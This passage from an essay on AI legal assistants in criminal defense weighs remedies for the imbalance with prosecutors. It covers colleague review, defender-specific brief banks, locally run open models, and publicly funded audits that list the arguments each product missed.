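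Colleagues can play the same role. One participant in the interview study described going to five offices to discuss a strategy, with each person thinking of something the others hadn't. That protection weakens if all five lawyers have already read the same assistant's memo. A defender office could ask one of them to read the file before the memo. This takes time that defenders often lack, so it makes most sense for serious charges.

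Defense-specific tools address the source of the imbalance more directly. Clark writes that vendors often design products for prosecutors and later sell them to defenders, which makes some defenders distrust them. Defenders may also worry that using the same system will make it harder to challenge the prosecution's use of it. A tool like New Jersey's brief bank draws instead on arguments defenders have made.

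But a bank of old briefs will tend to return arguments the office already knows, and it can't supply one that nobody there has tried. A tool for defenders also doesn't help prosecutors see the weaknesses in a case when they decide whether to charge, so fixing only the defense's assistant leaves mistakes at that earliest stage uncorrected.

Open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, would reduce defenders' dependence on vendors. The interview study argues that a defender's office could run one on its own computers, so evidence would not have to leave the building. It names Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 as models that run on common laptops and are good enough to sort and summarize documents. An office can also keep using the exact version it tested, while a commercial product may change suddenly.

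An open model can still be biased, though, and the models that leaned toward guilt in the Korean study were open. Running a model locally also takes technical staff, and much US case law remains in expensive databases. If every defender's office chose the same open model, they could all miss the same argument, while prosecutors using a different tool might notice it.

Someone has to measure whether all these remedies work. The interview study found no public benchmarks that would let defender offices check whether vendors' products perform as promised. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 240 hours of grading in the 60-file test would cost $24,000, not counting the work of preparing the files. A solo lawyer who can't afford Westlaw won't pay for that, but a state that buys AI for its prosecutors could fund one audit and share the results with both sides. The audit should list the arguments each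 product missed as well as the totals, because two products with the same side gap may miss entirely different arguments.
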